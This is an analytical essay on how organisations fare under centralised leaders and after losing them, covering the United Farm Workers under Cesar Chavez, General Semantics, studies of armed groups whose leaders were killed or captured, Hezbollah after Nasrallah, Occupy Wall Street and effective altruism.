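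### Why the poorest of three rivals won

California's growers had defeated every attempt to build a lasting farm workers' union since 1900. By the mid-1960s three organisations were trying again: Chavez's small association, a committee of the AFL-CIO (the main federation of American unions) and the Teamsters, then the country's largest union. *Why David Sometimes Wins* (Ganz, 2009) compares their choices at the same critical moments between 1959 and 1967. All three faced the same growers and political climate, so these can't explain why Chavez's association, which had the least money, won.

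Ganz's explanation is strategic capacity, the ability of a leadership team to devise good strategy. It depends on how motivated the members are, how much relevant knowledge they have between them, and how well they learn from what they try. A team has more of it if its members come from different backgrounds, know different people and have used different tactics. Ganz also favours regular, open argument that ends in a vote, because a vote settles what to do without requiring the minority to change its mind. He thinks leaders learn faster when their money comes from the people they serve, because outside grants let them repeat a mistake for as long as the grants last.

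The union's first contract shows how this worked. In March 1966, after seven months on strike, farm workers set out to march 300 miles from Delano to Sacramento, the state capital. The march was a protest, a Lenten pilgrimage and an advertisement for a consumer boycott of Schenley, a drinks company that owned 4,000 acres of grapes. Planning it took knowledge of churches, civil rights protests and life in the fields, while the rival leaders mostly knew other trade unionists. A week before the marchers were due to arrive, Schenley's lawyer telephoned Chavez to settle. By July 1970 the union had the whole table grape industry under contract.

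Three organisations are too few to show which of these factors mattered most, and Ganz knew which had won before he began. He had also taken part in the events he studied, becoming the union's organising director and sitting on its board. His comparison cannot separate the team's effect from that of Chavez, who led it.

But the union's recovery a few years later supports him. In 1973 most table grape growers signed with the Teamsters instead, which cost the UFW most of its members. The UFW responded with new strikes and boycotts, and pressed the state's governor, Jerry Brown, for a law to protect farm unions. *State Structures and Social Movement Strategies* (Wells and Villarejo, 2004) reports that Brown's first draft was closer to the growers' proposals than to the union's, and that he rewrote it after the union publicly denounced it. The Agricultural Labor Relations Act passed in 1975.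 By 1977 the union had more than 100 contracts and more than 50,000 dues-paying members.

### How Chavez gathered control

Chavez had most of the formal authority even in the good years. Frank Bardacke, who worked six seasons in the fields and later wrote a history of the union, explains in The Nation's *Cesar Chavez and the Farmworkers* that the UFW had no locals, the branches where union members usually elect their own officials. Headquarters appointed the field office staff, so members could not vote out an official who ignored them. Most of the union's income came from donations and government subsidies.

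The checks on Chavez were informal. The union was always in some urgent fight that he could not run alone, so his lawyers, organisers and boycott leaders held much of the real authority. In March 1977 the Teamsters agreed to stay out of the fields, which ended the most urgent fight and gave Chavez time to focus on the union's internal affairs.

Miriam Pawel's *Decisions of Long Ago Shape the Union Today* (Los Angeles Times, 2006) uses minutes, letters and tapes of meetings to reconstruct what followed. A few weeks before the agreement, Chavez had gathered the board at Synanon, a drug rehabilitation programme whose founder turned it into an authoritarian cult. There they learned the Game, in which a group accuses one person of bad behaviour and hurls abuse at them. Chavez brought the Game to the union's remote headquarters, and for more than a year staff had to drive up to five hours every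 weekend to play it. That April, at a meeting that survivors call the "Monday night massacre", Chavez's followers denounced and expelled volunteers for offences ranging from smoking cannabis to betraying the union.

Chavez had reasons to want more control. The union had grown quickly, its finances were confused, and he had received death threats. But his remedies removed the people who had made it successful. In late summer 1977 he persuaded the board to stop organising new workers until the union had solved its problems of loyalty and management. The next year its lawyers, who earned about $600 a month while most staff got $5 a week plus room and board, asked for a raise. Chavez turned the request into a vote on whether the union should pay staff at all. He won by one vote, and most of the lawyers left.

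People warned Chavez. In the winter of 1976–77 boycott workers in Seattle wrote that the union was firing people on flimsy charges. In early 1978 Ganz complained that Chavez was neglecting strategy for the Game, and a year later Chavez's brother Richard told the board that the Game was destructive. Chavez did not change his plan, and after 1981 he abandoned organising almost entirely. The union returned to it in earnest only after his death, about 15 years after Ganz's warning.

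Many others kept their doubts to themselves. When staff questioned a purge, Chris Hartmire, a Presbyterian minister close to Chavez, would tell them that Chavez saw the whole picture and they did not. Larry Tramutola, who took part in the denunciations, recalled that people could rationalise them "as long as something bigger was happening". In the economists' models, errors at the centre can survive because people withhold information. Here they survived for a less familiar reason. Some board members knew what was going on, but the union was winning and they gave Chavez the credit.

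Campbell (2010), in a review also titled *Why David Sometimes Wins*, doubts that the Game and the purges explain enough. Experienced organisers such as Tony Orendain and Jim Drake had left earlier, and decisions were already personal while Ganz sat on the board. This fits Bardacke's view that the fault lay in the union's structure from the start. The two explanations are compatible. A union without elected locals could still do well while its leader had to argue with capable colleagues, but once they had left, members had no way to correct him.

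### The strike that Chavez did not want

In 1979 the members briefly corrected Chavez. Vegetable workers had been on strike for seven months when he told their leaders, at a secret meeting in August, that the union had spent $2.8 million on the strike and was broke. He wanted to send the workers out to promote a boycott. The leaders argued for more than 90 minutes for extending the strike instead, and within days more workers walked out.

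The growers soon settled, agreeing to wages starting at $5 an hour and significant medical benefits. Unusually hot weather had helped the workers by hurrying the harvest, but they had still judged the growers' position better than headquarters had, as Hayek's argument about local knowledge would predict. Chavez did have reason to be cautious, because growers had begun to sue for damage caused by strikes, and one of them, Maggio, eventually won $1.7 million.

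The settlement also provided for full-time union representatives, elected by the workers and paid by the growers. For the first time the UFW had officials who did not owe their posts to Chavez. In 1981 some of them backed candidates for the board, which had no farm workers on it. Chavez used a parliamentary manoeuvre to prevent a contested vote, and about 50 delegates walked out. He later fired the representatives. A judge ruled in 1982 that he had no right to fire them, but by then the contracts were expiring and many of them had lost their jobs.

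### Was centralisation to blame?

The union's leaders blamed its decline on Republican governors and a flood of immigrant labour. Bardacke thinks this is "not entirely wrong". Wells and Villarejo test this explanation against the timing of the decline, using state records of farm workers' votes on whether to unionise.

| Year to June | Elections held | Votes cast | Elections that unions won |
|---|---|---|---|
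| 1978 | 122 | 9,302 | 105 |
| 1979 | 67 | 5,640 | 47 |
| 1980 | 38 | 1,611 | 25 |

Union victories fell by 76% in two years while Jerry Brown was still governor. As late as 1982, members sympathetic to the union held a four-to-one majority on the board that enforced the labour law. George Deukmejian, the growers' candidate, took office only in January 1983. He then cut the board's budget by 28%, and his chief prosecutor dismissed up to 92% of complaints in a year, most of them from workers. These changes help explain why the union never recovered, but they came too late to have started its decline.

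Labour supply also changed too late. Mexico's economic crisis brought many more workers north in the early 1980s, and growers increasingly hired through contractors. Contractors' crews are harder to organise because they may work on ten farms in a season.

The effects of employers' resistance are harder to separate from those of the union's own mistakes, because growers changed tactics in the same years. Some moved their farms or changed crops to get rid of unionised workers, and the lawsuits began in April 1979, just after the union lost most of its lawyers. A determined opponent does more damage to an organisation that has already weakened itself, so it may be impossible to divide the blame between the growers and the union.

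The end of the contest with the Teamsters is another possible cause of the decline. Both unions had rushed to hold elections while they were competing, so some decline was likely once one of them withdrew. But the Teamsters had left by March 1977, and the following year still had 122 elections. That also complicates the case against Chavez, whose board voted to stop organising at the start of that year, about a year before elections fell. The delay may be partly because striking workers and field staff kept starting their own campaigns. Eliseo Medina, a former farm worker who ran the organising department for three months in 1978, won 13 elections and gained 3,030 members. He resigned that September.

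A brief revival in 1980 also began from below, when workers walked out of the garlic fields and field staff helped spread the walkout. Chavez supported it, then withdrew resources, and very few contracts followed. When Tramutola came to headquarters expecting to discuss the season's victories, Chavez asked him whether he was taking orders from Moscow.

These accounts are less independent than they seem. Ganz was one of Pawel's witnesses, and Wells and Villarejo especially thank him for sharing his experience, so any mistake he made could appear in all of them. But the election figures came from a state agency and Pawel worked partly from recordings, so the main sequence of events does not depend on Ganz's memory. Centralisation probably started the union's decline, and hostile politics, growers and changes in the labour market then made it much deeper and longer.

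Estimates of the union's peak membership range from 50,000 to 100,000. Wells and Villarejo put membership at about 40,000 by the mid-1980s and between 7,000 and 8,000 at the turn of the century. It was around 6,000 when Bardacke published his book.

### Sixty years of silence

More serious accusations became public in March 2026. According to Michigan Public's *Cesar Chavez abused and raped women and girls, NYT investigation says* (2026), two women, both daughters of organisers in the movement, told The New York Times that Chavez had sexually abused them in the 1970s, when they were children. Dolores Huerta, who founded the union with Chavez, said he had abused her in the 1960s.

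Huerta had publicly defended Chavez's leadership for decades. In *César Chávez, noted for his Catholicism, accused of sexually abusing labor rights leader Dolores Huerta*, Figueroa (2026) reports that Huerta said she stayed silent for 60 years because she feared that speaking would hurt the farm workers. She saw the union as the only way to secure their rights.

Abuse also happens in organisations with elected branches, and nobody can say whether such branches would have exposed this case. But Huerta's reason for staying silent is especially strong where one person embodies a cause. Exposing him harms the people the cause is meant to help, so even someone who does not fear him has a reason to keep quiet. A board that relies on complaints to learn about such a leader may receive none.

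### Office without skill, and skill without office

Chavez died in 1993 and his son-in-law, Arturo Rodriguez, took over in an orderly transfer of power. Rodriguez was more interested in organising. He began a large campaign among strawberry workers in 1995 and signed contracts in several other crops. Even so, the state held only about four farm union elections a year in the late 1990s. By then the union faced harder conditions than in 1977 and had far fewer experienced people.

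The sociologist Samo Burja calls the difficulty of replacing a founder the succession problem. *The Succession Problem Destroys Organizations* explains that a successor needs both the power to steer an institution and the skill to do it well. An unskilled successor will make poor decisions that others have to carry out, and a skilled one without power can see what needs doing but can't get it done.

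Medina had the skill, and organisers and workers widely regarded him as Chavez's natural successor, but Chavez did not try to keep him when he resigned. Rulers often face a dilemma that *Last step to the throne*, a paper on autocracies, calls the "crown prince problem". Giving an heir power early makes the handover easier, but the heir may try to take over before the ruler is ready to go. Nobody has shown that Chavez saw Medina as a threat, but leaders who fear rivals tend to lose the people who could replace them.

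*How Roman Emperors Handled The Succession Problem* (2019) reports that Burja looks for solutions to the problem among Roman emperors and Japanese businessmen. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) puts more weight on rules than on the choice of heir. The empires of Alexander, Genghis Khan and Charlemagne all broke up when generals or grandsons fought over them, and realms lasted only if they developed institutions to regulate succession. Locals with elected leaders could have helped the UFW with both heirs and rules, by training future leaders and giving them a legitimate route to the top.

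### General Semantics after Korzybski

Alfred Korzybski founded General Semantics in the 1930s to improve the world by improving human reasoning. His Institute of General Semantics taught seminars that at first lasted about three weeks, and his ideas influenced science fiction writers such as Robert Heinlein. After he died in 1950, the movement's best-known figure was S. I. Hayakawa, who was sure it would outlive its founder because its society was "built on the subject and not the man".

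In *Why do social movements fail*, Sempere thinks Hayakawa was wrong. Hayakawa won the presidency of the society, then left to run a university. The society's magazine and the institute quarrelled over money, the seminars shrank to weekends, and by 2003 the institute was considering becoming part of a Texas university to survive.

A leading member of the movement gave an explanation that fits Burja's account. She guessed that only about 30 of the people she had known had adequately mastered the system, and she regretted that she and Korzybski had not trained a few people thoroughly before encouraging anyone to popularise it. With so few experts, the movement had little chance of finding one who could also lead.

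But the evidence is too thin to blame Korzybski's death. Sempere calls his analysis "time-capped" and suggests that a historian might do a deeper one. He lists the death as one of eight possible causes, including that the courses may not have worked and that other schools of thought rediscovered the same insights. He has no membership figures from before and after 1950, and no similar movement with a longer-lived founder for comparison. The institute also lasted more than half a century after Korzybski died, which suggests that it could function without him, whereas the young Norwegian firms whose founders died suffered within a few years.

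### Capture from inside, and room for outsiders

Some people who build movements and online communities conclude more broadly from such histories that founders should not gather power they can't defend. Uniting many small groups makes it easier to tackle a large problem, but it also creates something worth capturing, and the founder's good intentions will not protect it once she has gone. Their favourite counterexample is George Washington, who gave up the American presidency after two terms and so strengthened a system that could protect his principles without him.

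The difficulty with this advice is that small groups often can't do the job. Californian farm workers had organised in separate ethnic associations and local strikes for half a century and won only short-term gains. It is easier to accept the more modest warning that anyone who centralises power should first work out how to protect it from corruption, but this tends to assume a good founder and bad heirs. The UFW changed while its founder was still in charge, so he would have needed to protect the union from himself too, by accepting rules he could not override.

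A founder's departure can also do good. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose stars lived. After a star's death, collaborators published about a fifth fewer articles in the subfield. Scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8% more, and their articles were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. They also drew on different earlier research, which suggests that the star's presence had discouraged new approaches, intentionally or not.

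Research fields recover in this way because people with other ideas are already working in many independent laboratories. The UFW had driven such people out long before Chavez died. Medina and Ganz had left, and Chava Bustamante, a leader of the 1979 strike, became an officer in a union of janitors and security guards. Sabino Lopez, another strike leader, told Pawel, "The union didn't want me, the growers didn't want me." He had refused jobs from growers so that nobody could call him their spy.

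## Armed groups whose leaders were killed or captured

Governments have killed or captured hundreds of leaders of armed groups since the 1970s, and researchers have recorded which groups survived. These cases are better evidence of what usually happens when an organisation loses its leader than the histories of two movements. Price (2012), in *Targeting Top Terrorists*, counted 204 such removals of leaders among 207 terrorist groups.

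Armed groups provide the largest body of evidence on what removing a leader does, but the evidence is biased because governments choose whom to target and when. *Does Decapitation Work?* (Johnston 2012) points out that governments tend to remove leaders at turning points, when the government may already be winning or losing. Observers can then wrongly credit the removal for the collapse of a group that might have collapsed anyway, or blame it for violence that kept rising because the group was already growing. Counting attacks before and after a leader's death therefore can't show what the death caused.

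### Why losing a leader can look harmless

The political scientist Jenna Jordan published an early large study, *When Heads Roll*, in 2009. According to The Dish's *Cutting The Head Off The Snake* (2011), 53% of the groups that lost a leader fell apart, compared with 70% of those that kept theirs. Jordan found that older, larger and religious groups were especially likely to survive. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) reports her warning that surviving groups may become more lethal as younger and more radical people take over.

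These percentages can make losing a leader look helpful to a group even if it has no effect, because a group has to survive long enough to lose its leader. Suppose that 100 groups form and 30 collapse in their first year, before any government reaches their leaders. Governments then remove the leaders of 35 of the remaining 70, chosen at random. If removal has no effect and 14 groups later collapse in each half, the collapse rate is 40% (14 of 35) among groups that lost a leader and 68% (44 of 65) among the rest. The second rate is higher only because the 30 groups that collapsed in the first year all count as having kept their leaders.

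Price avoids this problem by estimating the rate at which groups active in a given year end. He counts a group as having lost its leader only from the year it happens. He includes groups that had carried out at least four attacks, one of them fatal, plus a few that major governments had listed as terrorists. He treats a group as finished if it went two years without an attack.

Groups that had lost a leader ended at 3.6 to 6.7 times the rate of the others. The exact figure depends on whether the model lets the effect last for one year, two years or indefinitely. In a further model, the effect also depends on age:

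multiplier = e^(2.17 − 0.073t)

where t is the group's age in years. A new group that loses its leader is 8.8 times as likely to end as one that does not. At ten years the multiplier is 4.2, and at twenty it is 2.0. Price thinks the loss may have no effect by then, presumably because the estimate for such old groups is too uncertain to rule that out.

His method does not account for governments choosing when to kill or capture a leader. As a check, he looked at leaders who died of illness or in accidents, because governments do not choose when those deaths happen. Groups that lost a leader this way ended at about 2.5 times the usual rate, but there were so few of these deaths that the result could be chance.

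A group was also 4.7 times as likely to end in the year its leader resigned, and 5.8 times as likely in the year it expelled its leader. Any change of leader might therefore endanger an armed group, but Price's list of other departures includes leaders who accepted a ceasefire and entered politics, and their groups may have stopped fighting because they had a deal.

### Comparing successes with near misses

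Johnston compared successful attempts to remove a leader with failed ones. In an average year, about 9% of the wars in his data ended. Suppose governments make these attempts only when they are close to victory, so that 30% of those wars would end within the year anyway. Even if removing a leader had no effect, comparing years with a removal to ordinary years would show a rise of 21 percentage points. Failed attempts happen in the same favourable conditions, so 30% of those wars would end too, and comparing them with the successes would correctly show no effect.

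Comparing successful attempts to kill or capture leaders with failed ones works if success depends on luck, as it often does. One Chechen leader, for example, escaped because his travel plans changed shortly before a journey, which had nothing to do with his organisation's strength. The comparison is therefore closer to an experiment than a before-and-after count is.

Johnston found 118 attempts to kill or capture leaders in 90 campaigns by governments against guerrilla groups between 1975 and 2003. Forty-six of them removed the group's top leader. He then checked whether the successes and failures had taken place in similar conditions. The countries were about equally rich and democratic, their armies were of similar size, and the fighting took place in similar terrain. The only notable difference was population, which was typically about twice as large in countries where attempts succeeded.

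A campaign was 27 percentage points more likely to end in the year of a successful attempt to kill or capture a leader than in the year of a failed one. The estimate is imprecise, with a range of about 12 to 43 points. The government was 32 points more likely to win. Effects on the number of attacks and deaths appeared reliably only after Johnston allowed for differences between regions and types of attempt.

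A gap between successes and failures could also appear if failed attempts made groups stronger, so Johnston compared successful and failed attempts with similar years in which nobody had tried to remove the leader. Successful attempts made a campaign 28 percentage points more likely to end, while failed ones barely changed the likelihood.

His design still has a weakness, because none of the conditions he checked measures how united the group was before the attempt. He notes that a leader's own followers may secretly give governments the information they use to find him. A group whose members inform on its leader is more likely to lose him, and may also be more likely to fall apart whoever leads it.

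It is also unclear why removing a leader works. Johnston found that a leader's death raised the chance that a campaign would end by 38 percentage points, but capture raised it by only about 3, which could easily be chance. Both remove the leader, so they should do similar damage if the group suffers mainly from losing his decisions. The difference may arise because leaders often die in battles where the group also suffers other heavy losses. Price, however, found no reliable difference between death and capture.

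### Why the researchers disagree

The three studies measured different outcomes and used different comparisons.

| Study | Outcome | Time allowed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan (2009) | The group collapses | Two years | Groups that kept their leaders |
| Price | The group stops attacking for two years | One year, two years or no limit | Groups that had not yet lost a leader |
| Johnston | Fighting drops below a threshold, or the government wins | The same year | Campaigns with a failed attempt |

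Price considers Jordan's two-year limit too strict because only 40 of the 131 groups in his data that lost a leader ended within two years. Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, replies that if a group declines ten years after losing its leader, something else may have caused the decline. Her objection is a good reason to distrust the longest follow-ups, but Price also found higher rates when he limited the effect to one or two years. The time limit therefore cannot explain the whole disagreement, and the choice of comparison group probably matters more.

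Jordan also objects to Johnston's use of near misses as a comparison, because a group whose leader survived one attempt may have lost other leaders before or since. She wants a comparison with groups that never lost a leader. A government deciding whether to target leaders needs that comparison, but near misses better show what losing a leader does to an organisation, because they hold the circumstances roughly constant.

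Jordan and Price both found that old groups withstand the loss of a leader better. Johnston's data do not clearly contradict this finding. They are compatible with the effect of removing a leader growing, shrinking or staying the same as campaigns lengthen. His estimated effect on government victory was larger in campaigns that had lasted more than ten years (46 points) than in shorter ones (28 points), but he had only 27 cases from long campaigns, and the difference between the estimates is no larger than its standard error.

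Together, the studies suggest that losing a leader makes an armed group more likely to end, but most groups survive for at least two years afterwards.

### What helps a group survive

In a later book, *Leadership Decapitation*, Jordan studied more than 1,000 leadership removals and 180 groups. According to the Texas National Security Review (2021), she attributes groups' resilience to bureaucracy, popular support and ideology.

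A bureaucratic group has written rules and fixed jobs, so a new leader takes over an organisation that can already recruit and raise money. The sociologist Max Weber called part of the shift to bureaucracy the routinisation of charisma, in which followers who once obeyed an exceptional person come to obey an office and its rules. Jordan gives the example of al-Qaida in Iraq. Both it and its successor, the Islamic State of Iraq, developed bureaucratic habits even though their documents could help their enemies.

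Many leaders avoid this, according to Price, because written procedures can help a government destroy the group, and a deputy who knows how to run it can also take it over. The risk from deputies is the crown prince problem again, in a setting where the losing side may be killed. Abimael Guzmán, who led the Shining Path in Peru, was so afraid of a coup that he prepared none of his lieutenants to command without him. His capture in 1992 crippled the group's attempt to take power. In Sri Lanka, after the authorities captured the leader of the communist JVP, its commanders could not carry out the operations he had planned.

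By contrast, Johnston's list of removals includes five leaders of the Armed Islamic Group in Algeria between 1992 and 2002. The group must have replaced its leader at least four times, though this does not show that the replacements were any good.

There is less systematic evidence that trained deputies help. Price's closest measure was whether a group had more than one leader. This made no significant difference, but he admits that it is a weak measure of how a group is organised. Deputies may also have the skills to run a group but lack the leader's authority, which is the usual problem in succession. After the arrest of Andreas Baader, who led the Red Army Faction in West Germany, his would-be successors may have been better organisers than he was, but they lacked his standing as an ideologue and never gained the same control.

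Popular support helps a group survive the loss of its leader because recruits and money keep arriving whoever is in charge. Allies seem to help too. In Price's data, groups with allies ended at about half the rate of groups without them.

Price's statistical models contradict Jordan's conclusion about group size, but his counts partly support it. Among groups with fewer than 100 members, 36 of the 37 that lost a leader ended, compared with 8 of the 11 that did not lose one. Among groups with at least 1,000 members, the proportions were almost the same, at 18 of 31 and 23 of 41. These counts don't account for how long each group had existed, so they are only suggestive, but they fit the idea that a large organisation has more people who can take over parts of the leader's job.

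Price and Jordan also seem to contradict each other about religious groups. In Price's data, religious groups ended at about a quarter of the rate of nationalist ones, but losing a leader hurt them almost five times as much. If these two effects multiply, as the structure of his model suggests, a religious group would be much more durable than a nationalist one until it lost its leader, and about as durable afterwards. Price thinks losing a leader hurts religious groups more because their followers rely on the leader to interpret the doctrine. The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo, whose leader had built its beliefs out of several religions, lost more than 90% of its members in the 1990s, the decade in which he was arrested.

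None of this evidence shows how well these groups corrected their leaders' mistakes. Price argues that in a group in hiding, the leader may be the members' only source of information, so they are unlikely to challenge him and the group learns slowly. Jordan answers that even a very cohesive group can learn, but neither of them tested their claim.

### Hezbollah after Nasrallah

The killing of Hassan Nasrallah shows how hard it still is to isolate the effect of one leader. Nasrallah had led the Lebanese group Hezbollah since 1992 when Israel killed him on 27 September 2024. Hezbollah had most of the traits Jordan associates with survival. It was about forty years old, held seats in parliament, ran schools and hospitals, and had deep support among Lebanon's Shia Muslims.

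Hezbollah also had deputies who could replace Nasrallah. Israel killed his expected successor, Hashem Safieddine, within days of Nasrallah's death, but on 29 October the group chose Naim Qassem, who had been deputy leader for 33 years. Al-Qaida took longer in 2011. It named Osama bin Laden's deputy as his successor after about six weeks, even though bin Laden had been the world's most wanted man for years.

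Hezbollah survived Nasrallah's death, and a ceasefire between it and Israel began on 27 November. The group was much weaker, but nobody knows how much of that was due to his death. It also lost many of its senior commanders in the same few months, and in December its ally Bashar al-Assad fell from power in Syria, which cut its main supply route from Iran. No comparable group suffered the same losses but kept its leader, so the effect of Nasrallah's death can't be separated from the effects of the other losses.

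It is also unclear how much of Nasrallah's authority passed to Qassem along with the title. Outsiders can't easily see whether the surviving commanders obey Qassem as they obeyed Nasrallah, or how many of the important decisions Iran now makes.

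## Movements without a formal leader: Occupy Wall Street and effective altruism

One way to avoid the risk that losing a leader can destroy a group is never to have one. This also leaves governments no leader to arrest or bribe. Occupy Wall Street, a protest movement against economic inequality that began in New York in 2011, rejected leaders on principle. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, never appointed one. Nobody had formal authority over either movement as a whole, but some people had far more influence than others.

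### Freeman's case against structurelessness

The best-known explanation of why this happens comes from the American women's liberation movement, where most groups had no officers or rules. In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, Freeman (1972) thought the lack of structure suited groups that met to talk about their lives, but caused trouble when they wanted to do something else.

She starts from the claim that no group can be without structure. People who keep meeting will develop habits about who speaks and whom to consult. They can only choose whether to make these rules formal, and if they don't, only a few people will know them.

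Power then depends on friendship. Friends talk between meetings, pass on news and support each other in discussions, so they have more influence than people who come alone. If a group has only one circle of friends, that circle runs the group. Freeman calls the circle an elite but not a conspiracy, since its members may not want the role. Background, personality and free time determine who gets in, and competence matters little.

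The members of this elite have real authority, but the group never chose them or formally gave them power, so it has no way to remove them. They may still listen to everyone else, but the group cannot make them do so.

If a movement has no spokesperson, journalists who want to know the movement's position ask whichever members have attracted public attention. The movement can't remove these "stars" because it did not appoint them. Other members resent and attack them, and the stars then either leave or stop feeling responsible to the movement.

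Freeman accepts that an informal group can work if it is small and has one narrow task, and if its members are alike, talk constantly, and none of them is indispensable. She puts the usual limit at about five people, or 10 to 15 if they work in overlapping subgroups. Size matters because the number of pairs who need to understand each other grows much faster than the group. Five people form 10 pairs, 15 people form 105, and 400 people form 79,800.

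Freeman wants groups to delegate specific tasks democratically to people who must answer to the group, rather than to a single boss. She also wants groups to rotate those tasks and share information and resources widely. *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (1974), a reply in the anarchist magazine *Black Rose*, called her essay destructive and accused it of distortion. Freeman relied on her own observations, so she could not show how often informal elites form, but Occupy later provided a much larger test of her argument.

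### How Occupy made decisions

In July 2011 the magazine Adbusters called for an occupation near Wall Street, and a group of mostly experienced activists planned it at weekly open meetings. About 2,000 people came on 17 September and set up camp in Zuccotti Park. For *Changing the Subject* (2013), Milkman, Luce and Lewis interviewed 25 core activists and surveyed 729 people at a later rally. They report that the General Assembly, which anyone could attend, was the only official decision-making body. Working groups handled jobs such as food and security.

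The assembly decided by consensus. Facilitators kept a list of people who wanted to speak, the crowd showed approval or disapproval with hand signals, and anyone with a strong objection could block a proposal. The anthropologist David Graeber, who helped plan the occupation, recalls in Common Dreams' *Enacting the Impossible (On Consensus Decision Making)* (2011) that, as far as the organisers knew, nobody had ever made consensus work in a mass assembly.

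Sah and Stiglitz's rule requires both reviewers to approve a proposal, and pure consensus extends that requirement to the whole crowd. Suppose each person has an independent 1% chance of blocking a good proposal. The proposal passes 90% of the time with ten people, but only 1.8% of the time with 400 (0.99⁴⁰⁰). Occupy therefore let a large majority override a block. Milkman and colleagues put the threshold at 90%, whereas Graeber, in *Some Remarks on Consensus*, remembers the first planning meeting agreeing on two-thirds. In an assembly of 400, it takes 41 people to stop a proposal under the 90% rule and 134 under the two-thirds rule.

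An override does not shorten discussion. The crowd repeated each speaker's words so that people further back could hear. If 400 people each spoke for one minute and the crowd repeated everything once, the meeting would last more than 13 hours.

Occupy's assembly could be very good at catching errors. In the second week, a small group presented a draft declaration that described humanity as one race, as if divisions of race, gender and class were over. Some South Asian activists, most of whom had never been to the park before that evening, blocked the wording. After a couple of hours of argument, the assembly agreed on a new text. By comparison, the United Farm Workers took about 15 years to return to organising after Ganz's warning.

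But the rule that let those newcomers speak also let in police informers and people who only wanted to disrupt. As hundreds and sometimes thousands of people turned up, the assembly became less and less able to decide anything.

An informal elite formed too. Michelle Crentsil, an activist in the movement, said that those who ran meetings or appeared on television were often white, male and highly educated. Ten years later, Milkman, Luce and Lewis spoke again to most of the people they had interviewed. Their article in The Nation (2021) uses Freeman's phrase to describe the movement's problems. Her essay is so well known among activists that it may have shaped how they remember events, but their complaints closely match her prediction.

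### Fast growth, then a freeze

By mid-October, protesters had held or planned demonstrations in 951 cities in 82 countries. People elsewhere could see what was happening in Zuccotti Park and copy it without asking permission. Police pepper-sprayed peaceful protesters and arrested 700 people on the Brooklyn Bridge, and the heavy media coverage that followed helped the movement spread.

Occupy also refused to issue demands, so people with different complaints could join. In the survey, nearly half of respondents gave inequality as a reason for their support, while others mentioned student debt, health care or immigrants' rights.

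A central leadership might never have approved the plan, since most of the core activists were sceptical of it. The organiser Jonathan Smucker thought it needed people who had not yet learned what wouldn't work. This supports Sah and Stiglitz's point that letting anyone launch a project means missing fewer good ones. But many calls to action fail for each one that succeeds. Another group's attempt to occupy the same park in June is now largely forgotten.

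Occupy had no leader who could be removed, but it depended on the park. The police cleared the park on 15 November, and the movement could not agree on what to do next. In *Twitter and Tear Gas*, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci calls this a tactical freeze, in which a movement can't develop and agree on new tactics after its first rapid growth.

She gives several reasons for it. Such movements have no accepted way to decide when members disagree, and their members distrust elections and institutions. The occupation also becomes valuable in itself, so people return to the one tactic they all agreed on. Members of earlier movements spent months organising a large protest, and through that tedious work they learned to trust each other and to delegate. Social media lets members skip the work, but then they never learn those skills. Some Occupy protesters resisted a spokescouncil, in which working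 groups would report back to the full assembly, because they thought it was too hierarchical.

By contrast, the American civil rights movement shifted from boycotts and sit-ins to freedom rides and marches because its members were willing to follow their leaders' decisions.

Tufekci's clearest example of failed negotiation comes from Gezi Park in Istanbul, where protesters were resisting a plan to demolish the park. When the government made them an offer, they held long meetings but had no way to make a binding decision. Some began taking down their tents while others stayed. The police drove them out within hours of the prime minister telling them to leave. Some officials had wanted to negotiate an end to the protest but could find nobody to negotiate with.

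The same weakness can protect a movement. During the Egyptian uprising of 2011, the government invited Wael Ghonim, who ran a popular protest page on Facebook, to the presidential palace. He could not have sold out the protesters in Tahrir Square, because they did not take orders from him. He later became one of Freeman's stars, and fellow activists attacked him so persistently that he left social media for two years.

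Tufekci overstates the freeze when she writes that Occupy largely dispersed until Bernie Sanders ran for president in 2016. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, a network called Occupy Sandy organised tens of thousands of relief workers. The freeze affected the movement as a whole much more than its parts, which could take on a new task without anyone else's agreement. A small group in Spain escaped a similar freeze by breaking away to found the political party Podemos.

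### Did Occupy need to negotiate?

Occupy's defenders reply that it succeeded without negotiating. Milkman and colleagues credit it with bringing inequality into mainstream political debate and training a new generation of activists, many of whom later worked for Sanders, Black Lives Matter or trade unions. On this view, a list of demands would have narrowed the movement's appeal, and any concessions it won might have been small.

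This reply is consistent with Tufekci's own categories. According to Waging Nonviolence's *Is it now too easy to organize mass protest?* (2018), she distinguishes among a movement's abilities to change public debate, to disrupt business as usual and to influence elections. Occupy was strong at changing public debate but avoided electoral politics, which the conservative Tea Party movement used to great effect.

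Freeman had expected something similar. She wrote that an unstructured movement's ideas can spread widely, but that those needing coordinated political power will not be put into practice. Inequality continued to widen after 2011. Many of the activists whom Milkman and colleagues re-interviewed thought that having no leaders or demands had been necessary for Occupy's success but not sufficient. Many had also turned to electoral politics. These activists were judging their own life's work, and nobody can say how much the public debate would have changed without them. Still, their recognition of the limits of the movement's structure is significant because they had strong reasons to defend it.

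### Who decides in effective altruism?

Effective altruism has lasted much longer without a formal leader than Occupy Wall Street did, partly because it has offices, salaries and wealthy donors. In November 2022 it lost one of its largest donors when FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed and the public learned of his fraud. His charitable fund had said it might spend up to $1 billion in its first year.

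In *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA* (2023), the philosopher Will MacAskill tried to explain who had been making which decisions in effective altruism. Journalists often treated him as the movement's leader, although he never saw himself that way. He points out that nobody owns the name "effective altruism", anyone can join, and no chief executive is responsible for the whole movement. He calls it a "do-ocracy", in which people who want something done do it themselves after asking for others' views.

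But MacAskill also reports that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, supplied about 70% of the funding for building the movement. Anyone planning a movement-building project with a budget of $1 million a year or more probably needed its money. Two linked charities, together called Effective Ventures, housed most of the work. MacAskill lists 17 senior figures, including himself, all of whom had worked at Open Philanthropy or held senior posts at Effective Ventures.

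He thought this gave the movement "the worst of both worlds". Many people saw it as a single organisation, so they assumed somebody at the centre was dealing with any problem they noticed. Often nobody was dealing with it, and no one was responsible for making sure that somebody did.

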